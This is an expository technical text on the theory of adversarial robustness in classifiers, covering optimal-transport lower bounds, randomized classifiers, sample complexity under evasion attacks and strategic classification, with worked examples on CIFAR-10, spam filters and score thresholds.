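Under the standard attack, the best network on CIFAR-10 mislabels about 26% of images. Someone may train a much better one, or 26% may be close to the lowest error any classifier can reach. Testing more networks can't settle this, since each test covers only one network. For two classes, however, an exact formula gives the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have.

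### Pairs that defeat every classifier

Suppose an attacker can turn a spam message and a legitimate message into the same text. The classifier has to give that text a single label, so it gets one of the two originals wrong. With a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker can do this to any positive and negative input at most $2\varepsilon$ apart by moving both to the point halfway between them.

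Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into a bound. Let the two classes be equally likely, and pair every positive input with a negative one. If the two inputs in a pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, every classifier makes at least one error on them. So if a share $D$ of the pairs is farther apart than that, the adversarial risk is at least $\frac12(1-D)$. The strongest bound comes from the pairing with the smallest $D$:

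$$D=\min_{\text{pairings}}\ \Pr\big[\lVert x_+-x_-\rVert>2\varepsilon\big].$$

Finding this pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is 0 for distances up to $2\varepsilon$ and 1 for greater distances.

The bound is also exact. If the owner may use any rule whatever, the lowest possible adversarial risk is

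$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\,(1-D).$$

In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the formula. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive bounds that hold for every classifier.

For a finite set of inputs, the formula follows from the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result on matchings. Suppose a line joins every pair of positive and negative inputs that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and let $M$ be the largest number of lines that share no endpoints. Any classifier makes at least one error for each of those lines, so it makes at least $M$ errors. By the theorem, some set of $M$ inputs includes an endpoint of every line. If the owner gives up on those inputs, no line connects the ones that are left, so the owner can label everything within $\varepsilon$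 of a remaining positive input "positive" and everything else "negative". No attack on a remaining input then succeeds, and the rule makes only $M$ errors.

The formula gives the 20% in the earlier example, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the true label is positive from 5 up, and everyone can move by 1. We can pair each score from 3 to 5 with the score 2 higher. The attacker can bring both scores in a pair to the same value, and these pairs include two fifths of the negatives. No pairing can include more, because negatives below 3 have no positive within 2 points. Therefore $D=3/5$, and the lowest possible error is $\frac12(1-\frac35)=20\%$, which any threshold from 4 to 6 achieves.

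With no attacker, $\varepsilon=0$ and the formula gives the ordinary minimum error, which comes only from inputs that occur in both classes. Pydi and Jog show that the minimum is 50% exactly when some pairing puts every positive within $2\varepsilon$ of the negative it is paired with. They also derive a weaker bound from the average distance between paired inputs, which is often easier to compute. In the score example, the average distance is 5 even for the closest pairing, so this bound is $\frac12(1-\frac52)$, which is useless because it is negative.

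This analysis assumes that an input keeps its original label when the attacker moves it. The assumption holds when a person raises a score without deserving to. It is also reasonable for small changes to a picture, but a large enough change can turn a handwritten 3 into a 7, and the formula would still count the answer "7" as an error. If the true label instead depended on the input's final position, a classifier that knew the true boundary would never err, whatever the attacker's budget.

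### How the best rule changes with the budget

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two normally distributed classes with the same spread and opposite means. The attacker does best by shifting every input of a class by the same amount, towards the other class. A linear classifier attains the lowest possible error. If the features have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their means are $\mu_i$ for positives and $-\mu_i$ for negatives (with $\mu_i\ge0$), and the attacker can move each feature by $\varepsilon$, that error is

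$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. Each feature loses $\varepsilon$ of its mean, and a feature whose mean is below $\varepsilon$ becomes worthless.

In the earlier example of 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 fooled the classifier almost every time. The formula shows that no classifier using these features could get its error below 50% against that attacker, because the budget is larger than each feature's mean and so is enough to cancel it. With a budget of 0.005, half of each mean would remain and the lowest possible error would be only 0.6%.

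The best weights depend on the attacker's budget, so a classifier built to resist an attack makes more errors when there isn't one. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1, another 100 features have a mean of 0.2 each, and all have noise of 1. If the attacker can move each feature by 0.2, the 100 weak features are worthless, and the best rule against the attack uses only the strong one.

| Rule | Error without attack | Error under attack |
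|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all 101 features) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack (uses one feature) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The weak features are informative, so an owner would want to use them if nobody were attacking. In this example, an owner who wants the lowest error under attack has to give up 14.6 points of clean accuracy, and no training method can avoid that.

Pydi and Jog found that the best rule for classifying even a single measurement can be sensitive to the attacker's budget. Suppose the measurement averages 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Without an attack, the best rule assigns values within 1.36 of zero to the narrower class, with an error of 34%. If the attacker can move the measurement by 0.5, the cutoff rises by about twice that amount, to 2.35, and the lowest possible error rises to 46%.

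### Minimum errors for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum error for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they took 2,000 training images in each of two classes. They measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, and used a standard matching program to find the best pairing. They then compared the resulting minimum with the error of an adversarially trained network on the same images.

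When the attacker's changes were limited by Euclidean distance, the networks' errors were above the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack could find more errors in the networks but can't change the minimum.

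When the attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount, as in the standard test, the minimum error was 0 except at a budget of half the pixel range. That budget is far above the standard one and lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat gray. These results give no reason to think that the best CIFAR-10 network's 26% error is close to the lowest possible, although they cover only two of the ten classes.

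However, a minimum of 0 on a sample is weak evidence that a good classifier exists for new images. A rule can reach 0 by memorizing the sample and giving everything near each image that image's label. The best rule for a sample is fitted to it, so its error there is on average no higher than the lowest possible error on the full population the sample was drawn from. A larger sample is also more likely to contain two similar images from different classes, so the computed minimum tends to rise with sample size. Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for these collections and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report minimums above 0, which means that under those attacks no classifier can be perfect even on its training images.

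The minimum error was calculated from the same images the network used, so a lack of training data can't explain why the network's error was higher. Either the network couldn't represent a good enough rule, or training failed to find one.

### A coin flip between two bad rules

So far the classifier has always given the same input the same label. In the example of the word filter and the image filter, the owner did better by choosing between them at random. Several groups have proposed doing the same with neural networks.

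*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with inputs on a line. All the negatives are at 0, half the positives are at −1 and half are at +1, and the two classes are equally likely. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The owner has two linear rules. The left rule calls inputs below −½ positive, and the right rule calls inputs above +½ positive.

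Without an attack, each rule misclassifies only the positives on the far side, for an error of 25%. Under attack, the left rule is always wrong. The attacker moves the negatives to −1, where the rule classifies them as positive, and moves the positives from −1 to 0, where the rule classifies them as negative. The rule already misclassifies the positives at +1. The right rule fails in the same way.

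Suppose the owner flips a fair coin for each input to decide which rule to use. The attacker can move a negative to −1 or +1, but only one of the rules calls an input at either position positive, so half of these attacks fail. Randomizing doesn't help with the positives, since both rules call an input at 0 negative.

| Classifier | Error on negatives | Error on positives | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
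| Left rule or right rule alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fair coin between them | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Always "negative" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

If the owner knew that the attacker always moved negatives to +1, the owner could always use the left rule and reduce the risk to 50%. The attacker can prevent this by flipping a coin of his own, which puts the game at a Nash equilibrium with a risk of 75%.

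Meunier and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general. The adversarial risk game is zero-sum, but von Neumann's theorem covers only games with finitely many moves, and this one has infinitely many classifiers and attacks. They show that if both sides may randomize and the loss meets some mild conditions,

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}]\;=\;\max_{Q}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}],$$

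where $\mu$ is the owner's distribution over classifiers and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs after the attack. As in von Neumann's theorem, the order of moves makes no difference. The game therefore has "no duality gap", meaning that the attacker gains nothing from knowing the owner's strategy, as long as he doesn't see the outcome of the draw. With finitely many classifiers there is an exact equilibrium, and otherwise there may be only strategies that come as close to one as desired.

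### With two labels, a vote does as well

The last row of the table undermines the example as an argument for randomizing. A rule that always answers "negative" has a risk of 50%, which is lower than the coin's. No classifier, randomized or not, can do better, because every positive is within 2 of every negative and $D=0$. The coin helped only because the owner had to choose between two rules that were both worse than always answering "negative".

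In 2023 Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues studied when a deterministic classifier can do as well as a randomized one. With two labels and no restriction on the classification rules, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. To prove this, let $q(z)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier calls input $z$ positive. For each cutoff $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic rule that calls $z$ positive when $q(z)>t$. For a given positive input, let $m$ be the lowest value of $q$ that the attacker can reach. The attacker fools the randomized classifier with probability $1-m$. He fools the deterministic rule exactly when $t\ge m$, which also has probability $1-m$ if $t$ is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for negatives, with the highest value of $q$ instead of the lowest. Averaged over all cutoffs, the deterministic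 rules therefore have the same adversarial risk as the randomized classifier, so at least one of them does no worse.

If the randomized classifier draws from a list of classifiers, each deterministic rule is a weighted vote among the same classifiers. In the example on the line, a vote with a low cutoff classifies an input as positive if either classifier does, for a risk of 100%. A vote with a high cutoff requires both to do so, which never happens, so it classifies every input as negative and has a risk of 50%. The two votes have an average risk of 75%, the same as the coin flip.

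When there are only two labels, the owner can therefore take a vote among the classifiers instead of drawing one at random, without losing robustness. Randomized smoothing already uses such a vote. The advantage of drawing at random is that it takes less computation, because the owner runs only one classifier on each input instead of all of them.

### With three labels, randomizing can win

The argument for voting fails when there are more than two labels. Take three inputs, one each from classes A, B and C, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and let the attacker move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. He can move any two of them to the midpoint of the side between them, but he can't move all three to the same point, because even the center of the triangle is about 1.15 from each corner.

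A deterministic classifier can get only one of the three inputs right. To protect A, it has to answer "A" at the midpoints of both sides that meet at A, and the attacker can then move B to one midpoint and C to the other. The lowest deterministic risk is therefore 2/3. If the owner instead flips a coin at each midpoint to choose between the two classes whose inputs can reach it, the classifier gets each input right half the time, and the risk is 1/2. No randomized classifier does better, because the error probabilities of any two inputs add up to at least 1.

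CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a random mixture of networks might do better there than any vote. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two, three and four networks against the standard budget of 8/255 and compared them with one adversarially trained network. The attacks used to train and test the mixtures accounted for the mixture's probabilities. Every mixture's accuracy under attack was more than one percentage point higher than the single network's, with no loss of clean accuracy.

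Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as training a single network, a mixture of three took eight times as long, and a mixture of four took twelve times as long. The researchers ran the training only twice for each setting and kept the better run, and they caution that the amount of computation required made precise conclusions difficult. They also didn't compare the mixtures with a vote of the same networks, so the improvement may come from having more networks rather than from choosing among them at random.

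### When each attack costs something

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) show that for every deterministic classifier with two labels, some randomized one does better. This seems to contradict the voting argument, but the results differ because their attacker is penalized for moving inputs. In one version he loses a fixed amount $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input he moves, and in another the penalty grows with the distance he moves it. The owner tries to minimize the attacker's net gain, which is the error rate minus the penalties.

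Suppose the penalty in the score example is $\lambda=0.3$, so the attacker gains from moving a person only if the move raises the chance of an error by more than 30 percentage points. With a threshold of 5, he moves everyone between 4 and 6 to the other side. The error is 20%, and his net gain is 20% × 0.7 = 14%. No deterministic rule can reduce his net gain below 14%, because he can always cause errors on at least 20% of people.

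Suppose the owner uses the threshold only 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the owner uses a second rule that reverses the labels between 4 and 6, which is the best response to the attack on the threshold. Moving someone between 4 and 6 across the threshold now causes an error with probability 0.8. The attacker can now also move someone at 6.5, whom the threshold alone would always label correctly, down to 5.5, where the second rule gives the wrong label. But this works only 20% of the time, which isn't worth a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves these people alone. The error falls to 16%, and the attacker's net gain falls to 20% × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10%.

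If moving people cost him nothing, he would also move those between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7. That would add 20% × 0.2 = 4% to the error and bring it back to exactly 20%. So randomizing helps in this example only because it lowers some attacks' chance of success enough that they are no longer worth their cost.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that their game has no Nash equilibrium in which both sides play deterministic strategies. This means only that once the attack is fixed, the owner would want to switch classifiers. Their conclusion that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense" doesn't follow, because an owner who has to commit before the attack can still have a best deterministic classifier, such as the threshold of 5 in the score example.

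Their experiment also probably overstates the mixture's robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The mixture uses an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network otherwise. If an attacker targets only the first network, and that network is as robust as the one trained alone, the mixture's accuracy can't exceed 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 54%, even if the second network never makes a mistake. The reported 55% is above this ceiling, so the test probably missed the worst attack. An attack that also fools the second network some of the time would lower the accuracy further.

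### What randomizing requires in practice

The classifiers in a mixture have to make different mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an owner with two classifiers that disagree on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input that fools one of the classifiers. If the owner happens to use the other one, the attack still works with probability $1-\delta$. The owner's best strategy is a fair coin, even if one classifier is much more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability

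$$1-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

Two binary classifiers can disagree on an input only if one of them is wrong. If they err on 5% and 10% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 15%, and choosing between them by a fair coin flip lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 92.5% at best. More accurate classifiers disagree less and so offer less protection. Vorobeychik and Li point out that this is no reason to use inaccurate classifiers, and that an attacker who finds an input that fools both will succeed whichever one is chosen.

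In Vorobeychik and Li's model, randomizing rarely helps against an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs instead of choosing one. Suppose the attack turns 30% of correct classifications into errors, whichever classifier is in use. If the better classifier then has an error of 33.5% and the worse one 37%, any mixture has an error between the two, so the owner does best to use only the better one. Vorobeychik and Li class most spam as indiscriminate and carefully aimed phishing messages as targeted.

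The owner also has to keep the outcome of each draw secret until the attacker has chosen his input. In the example on the line, an attacker who knew which rule had been drawn would fool it every time, and the risk of choosing by coin flip would rise from 75% back to 100%. Publishing the probabilities does no harm, since the calculation already assumes the attacker knows them.

Repeated attempts are harder to deal with. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the owner makes a new draw each time, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

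$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In the example on the line, a negative input gets past the coin flip half the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 75% with two attempts and 97% with five. If a spammer sends a million messages, half still get through. But an attacker who needs to get only one malicious file into a company can keep trying, so the coin flip only delays him.

If the owner makes one draw for each sender and keeps it, sending the same input again gets the same answer. But an attacker on the line can send one copy at −1 and another at +1, and one of them is certain to get through. When the owner makes a new draw for each attempt, at least one of two attempts gets through 75% of the time.

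A penalty for each attempt deters only attacks that aren't worth trying even once. In the score example with $\lambda=0.3$, the attacker has no reason to move someone from 6.5 to 5.5 for a 20% chance of an error, even if he can repeat the attempt. But each attempt on someone between 4 and 6 succeeds 80% of the time, so the attacker gains by trying until one works. Everyone in that range eventually gets the wrong label, which brings the share of people mislabeled back to 20%.

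## How much data and computation does learning against an opposed attacker take?

A classifier's owner who knew the whole population could work out the rule with the lowest possible error, but real owners have only a sample of labelled examples. The sample may be too small to pick out a good rule, or it may be large enough but the owner lacks a fast way to find the rule that fits it. An attacker affects both problems, and a fully opposed attacker is sometimes easier to handle than people with milder motives.

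### How many examples an ordinary classifier needs

Suppose the owner picks a rule from a fixed class, such as all straight lines in the plane, where each line accepts the points on one side. If the class is so flexible that it has a rule to fit every possible labeling of the sample, a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new inputs. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

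The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. Lines can produce all eight possible labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle. For any four points, at least one labeling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In general, linear classifiers with $n$ features have VC dimension $n+1$.

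Suppose the owner wants a rule whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the VC dimension is $d$, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the owner's tolerance for error, and $\rho$ will be the attacker's budget. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that the denominator is $\varepsilon$ only if some rule in the class makes no errors. For lines in the plane with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two formulas give about 3,000 and 150 examples, up to constant factors. The first formula doesn't guarantee a low error, because even the best rule in the class may make errors that no amount of data removes.

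### Counting patterns after an attack

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extends this theory to evasion. It replaces each rule with a "corrupted" version that has a third output, "always wrong", for every input the attacker can push across the boundary. If the boundary is a line, these inputs form a strip along both sides of it. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled inputs on which the corrupted rules can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. The sample bound has the same form as before, but with this dimension as $d$ and an extra logarithmic factor.

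An attacker can make the dimension smaller. For example, the class of all possible rules has infinite VC dimension, but if the attacker can turn any input into any other, the classifier's owner only has to learn which label is more common, and the adversarial dimension is 1.

The strategic VC dimension of Sundaram and colleagues instead counts patterns of labels after each person has made their best response, given their features and their preference $r$. Full opposition is the case where $r$ can be +1 or −1. A truly negative person with $r=1$ gets the label +1 exactly when the classifier is wrong about them, and a truly positive person with $r=-1$ gets −1 exactly when it is wrong about them. Each pattern of errors therefore matches one pattern of labels, so the two dimensions are equal. If the strategic dimension is $d$, learning takes at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$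 examples.

Allowing many strengths of preference can make the strategic dimension arbitrarily large, even when the ordinary and adversarial dimensions are both 1. With the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, the strategic dimension of any class is at most 2, provided nobody is indifferent. However complicated the rule is, only two numbers matter. People who want acceptance respond to the lowest cost of any accepted input, and people who want rejection respond to the lowest cost of any rejected input.

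For linear classifiers, the dimension is at most $n+1$ regardless of people's preferences, as long as a given move costs the same from every starting point. If the weights are scaled so that a move costing 1 changes the score by at most 1, people's moves shift their scores by amounts that depend on their preferences but not on the classifier. Such fixed shifts don't let linear scores produce any more label patterns.

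If the cost depends on the starting point, the dimension can be infinite even in the plane. For example, three people with almost identical features can form eight groups, counting the empty one. Eight marked points lie on a half-circle around them, one for each group. Each person can reach the points of the groups they belong to, the mirror images of those points, and everything in between. The owner can draw a line that cuts off any one marked point from all the others and accept only what lies beyond it, so that exactly the members of that point's group get in. The same construction works for any number of people.

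### When an infinite dimension rules out learning

If the dimension is infinite, a rule can fit the sample perfectly and still fail on new people. Whether a better method exists depends on what people want.

In an example from Filmus and colleagues, people are points on a line and can all move the same distance. Two people stand at 1⅓ and 2⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓. The class has four rules, which accept nothing, only 1.1, only 2.01, or only 1.11 and 2.11. No two rules accept the same point, so the class has VC dimension 1 if nobody moves. But if both people move to be accepted whenever they can, the four rules admit nobody, only the first person, only the second, or both. With more decimal places, the same construction can produce every combination of admitted people for a group of any size.

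Suppose there are 300 self-interested people, and a random subset of them deserves acceptance. Some rule in the extended class classifies all 300 correctly. But the owner can learn nothing about the other 200 from the labels of 100, so no method can do better than guessing on those 200. Filmus and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 that becomes unlearnable in this way for every reach, however small.

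Now suppose the attacker is fully opposed: all 300 people deserve rejection and want acceptance. Suppose also that the available rules are all those that wrongly admit exactly 100 of them. The actual population is a random 200 of the 300, so one of these rules makes no errors on it. An owner who has seen 100 examples can avoid rules that admit those people, but any remaining rule admits 100 of the others, at least half of whom belong to the population. The expected error is therefore at least 50 out of 200, or 25%. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) combines infinitely many such cases into one class of VC dimension 1, for which no sample is large enough.

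That result assumes a "proper" learner, one that has to output a rule from the class. An owner without this restriction could reject everyone and make no errors. A majority vote among three of the rules does the same, because each rule accepts different points and so no point gets two votes. The attacker can beat any one of the rules but not the vote, because each rule requires a different move and he can make only one.

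Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes, an improper learner that uses voting can get as close as desired to the best error in the class. This result covers linear classifiers facing attackers who can move some points farther than others, even though the adversarial dimension of these classifiers can be infinite.

Learning guarantees need extra conditions when the people being classified act in their own interest. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) essentially shows that learnable classes stay learnable when a known graph lists each person's possible moves. In the example on the line, by contrast, each person can reach a continuum of points. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) gets a positive result for every class of finite VC dimension by changing the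 loss function. Filmus and colleagues keep the ordinary loss but require that a fixed formula of arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms describe both the classification rules and the points each person can reach. This condition covers most classifiers in use, including common neural networks, and excludes classes that encode information in decimal places.

### What voting costs

The 2019 proof uses boosting, a method that trains a series of rules, each giving more weight to the inputs that earlier rules got wrong. Together, the rules vote on a label, and the vote is correct for every permitted alteration of every training example. Montasser and colleagues then cut the vote down to a few rules, each trained on a few examples. Because a small part of the sample determines the vote, it can't just have memorized the sample, so it also works on new inputs.

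The number of examples the proof requires depends on the size of that small part, which is about $d\times d^*$. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and inputs swapped. For linear classifiers $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, but for some classes it is as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 when $d=10$.

In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* removed the factor $d^*$. It uses bagging, which trains rules on random resamples of the data and takes a vote. The paper's bound still has extra logarithmic factors if every rule in the class makes errors under attack. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* removed those factors. Its bounds match those for learning without an attacker, up to constant factors.

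For the case in which some rule makes no errors under attack, Hanneke and Shaeiri analyze a method that trains a rule on every subset of the training examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote taken without one example fails on some altered version $z$ of that example, then at least half of the rules trained without the example get $z$ wrong, while every rule trained with it gets $z$ right. A rule that fails in this way on $r$ examples must have been trained without any of them, which is true of only one subset in $2^r$. Too many failures would therefore require more error patterns than a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that at most $60d$ examples can fail, however large the sample. For lines in the plane, $d = 3$ and the limit is 180, so 18,000 examples bring the expected error down to about 1%.

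The attacker makes learning take more computation. Training on every subset is infeasible, but training on a random selection of roughly $d^*$ of them is enough. Montasser shows that some classes need at least $d^*$ training runs, no matter how many examples the owner has, while three are enough for ordinary learning. The proofs also assume that each run finds the rule with the fewest errors under attack, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates.

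### Why robust networks can still need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that in a simple model, learning to resist an attacker takes much more data than ordinary learning. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each averaging 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with noise of standard deviation 5. The classifier's owner doesn't know this, so they flip the signs of the negative examples, average all the examples, and use the result as the classifier's weights.

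With a single example, the weights are mostly noise, but they still point roughly in the right direction, and the classifier errs on fewer than one in a thousand unaltered inputs. The average margin is 10,000. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.5 reduces the margin by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, about 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong under attack. Nine examples reduce the noise in the weights to a third. The attack then reduces the margin by only about 7,800, and the error under attack is about 1%.

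Schmidt and colleagues prove that, when one example is just enough to learn without an attack, learning a robust classifier takes on the order of $\rho^2\sqrt n$ examples. With fewer than a constant times $\rho^2\sqrt n/\log n$ examples, any method's error under attack is close to 50%.

This is compatible with the 2026 bounds, which have to hold for every distribution. For the hardest distributions, a linear classifier with $n$ features needs on the order of $n$ examples even without an attack. The distribution in Schmidt's model is so easy that one example is enough, and the attack raises that to something like $\sqrt n$, still far below $n$. An owner with easy data can therefore need many more examples because of an attack, an increase that the worst-case theory doesn't show.

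The number of training examples needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but an owner who first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs no more examples than without an attack. Handwritten digits, which are mostly black and white, resemble this model. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, adversarially trained networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on digits, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

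Some of the extra data can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, which is how often an attack changes the output and can be measured without labels. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple models, more data at first widens the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers.

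Recent measurements suggest that model size also matters. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a synthetic task from examples in their input. The number of extra examples they needed under attack grew with the square of the attacker's reach, as in Schmidt's formula, and the growth was 44% slower for the largest model than for the smallest. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks included random changes, masks and style shifts, so these results are weak evidence about a worst-case attacker.

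### Why opposition can make the computation easier

Even with no attacker, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a training set is NP-hard. Sundaram and colleagues therefore assume that the data are separable, meaning here that some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly after everyone has moved. The question is how quickly the owner can find such a classifier.

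Let $\lVert w\rVert$ be the most that a move of length 1 can change the score. For a person who opposes the classifier and can move by $\rho$, the owner needs

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\rho\lVert w\rVert\ \ge\ 0,$$

the worst-case margin from adversarial training. For a person who wants the correct label, the condition is

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)+\rho\lVert w\rVert\ \ge\ 0.$$

The weights that satisfy the first condition form a convex set, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Fast solvers depend on this property, which the solutions to the second condition lack.

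For example, suppose a truly positive person is at (2, 0) with a Euclidean reach of 1, $b=0$, and a score of 0 counts as acceptance. If the person cooperates, the classifier accepts them with weights (−0.5, 0.87) or (−0.5, −0.87), because their score starts at −1 and they can raise it by 1. With the average of these weights, (−0.5, 0), the score still starts at −1, but the weight vector is half as long, so the person can raise the score by only 0.5 and the classifier rejects them. If the person is opposed, the classifier accepts them with weights (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87), or the average of the two.

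Self-interested people who deserve acceptance are cooperating, so their conditions have the sign that makes the problem hard. But if everyone has the same reach, the owner can raise the threshold by $\rho\lVert w\rVert$, as in the example with scores from 0 to 10, and solve an ordinary problem. A similar shift works for every "essentially adversarial" population, in which each truly negative person wants acceptance at least as much as each truly positive one does, because everyone counts as opposed or neutral when measured from a suitably shifted threshold.

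Shifting the threshold fails when costs depend on the starting point, because no single shift then suits everyone. The table gives Sundaram and colleagues' results for separable data. "Opposed" means that no truly negative person prefers rejection and no truly positive person prefers acceptance.

| Cost of moving | Preferences | Finding an error-free linear rule | Strategic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
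| Same from every point | Opposed or essentially adversarial | Polynomial time | At most $n+1$ |
| Same from every point | Arbitrary | NP-hard | At most $n+1$ |
| Depends on the point | Opposed | Polynomial time | Can be infinite |
| Depends on the point | Essentially adversarial | NP-hard | Can be infinite |

In the third row, the owner can quickly find a rule that fits the sample but has no guarantee that it will work on new people. Montasser's bagging result provides that guarantee against a fully opposed attacker whose reach from each point is known. The owner trains a number of such rules proportional to $n$ on resampled data and combines them by vote. The procedure still runs in polynomial time.

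The hardness results apply only to finding a rule that fits the training data. Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether some other learning method could be fast. The result in the second row allows any mixture of preferences, so it doesn't prove that the problem is hard for a population with purely aligned incentives.

If the data aren't separable, the problem is NP-hard in every row. An owner facing opposed people can still minimize a convex surrogate loss of the worst-case margin, which remains convex in the weights. This loss is no longer convex in the weights when people cooperate.

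Hardt and colleagues had already shown that finding the best rule is NP-hard in general when the people being classified are self-interested and the classifier can be of any kind. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to local optima, rules that no small change improves. Finding one takes more than polynomial time unless every problem in a large family of local-search problems can be solved in polynomial time.

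## How much depends on what the attacker knows and can change?

Most of the results so far assume the attacker knows the classifier's exact parameters, which security researchers call a white-box attack. An attacker who knows less may only be able to submit inputs and see the labels, as a spammer can by sending mail to his own account. An attacker who never sees any labels from the classifier can still train his own if he has data like the owner's, and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one.

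### Why theorists assume full knowledge

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Theorists of adversarial classification take a similar view, because an owner can't count on keeping a classifier secret. Employees who know how it works leave, software gets copied, and an attacker can learn something about the classifier from every answer it gives.

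In the example of the word filter and the image filter, suppose the owner secretly runs the image filter and the spammer thinks either filter is equally likely. He expects 30 text messages or 40 images to get through, so he sends images, and 20 arrive. Once he learns which filter is running, he switches to text and 50 arrive. The random mixture lets 35 through whether or not he knows the odds. Secrecy lets fewer through on average than the mixture only if it lasts more than half the time, and the spammer can end it by sending a few test messages and counting how many arrive.

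Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge may overstate the threat. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer knows the filter exactly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005) called "unrealistic" in *Adversarial Learning*. They asked how many times an attacker would need to query the filter to make up for not knowing it. If the number is small, assuming full knowledge overstates the threat very little.

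### Finding a cheap disguise from yes-or-no answers

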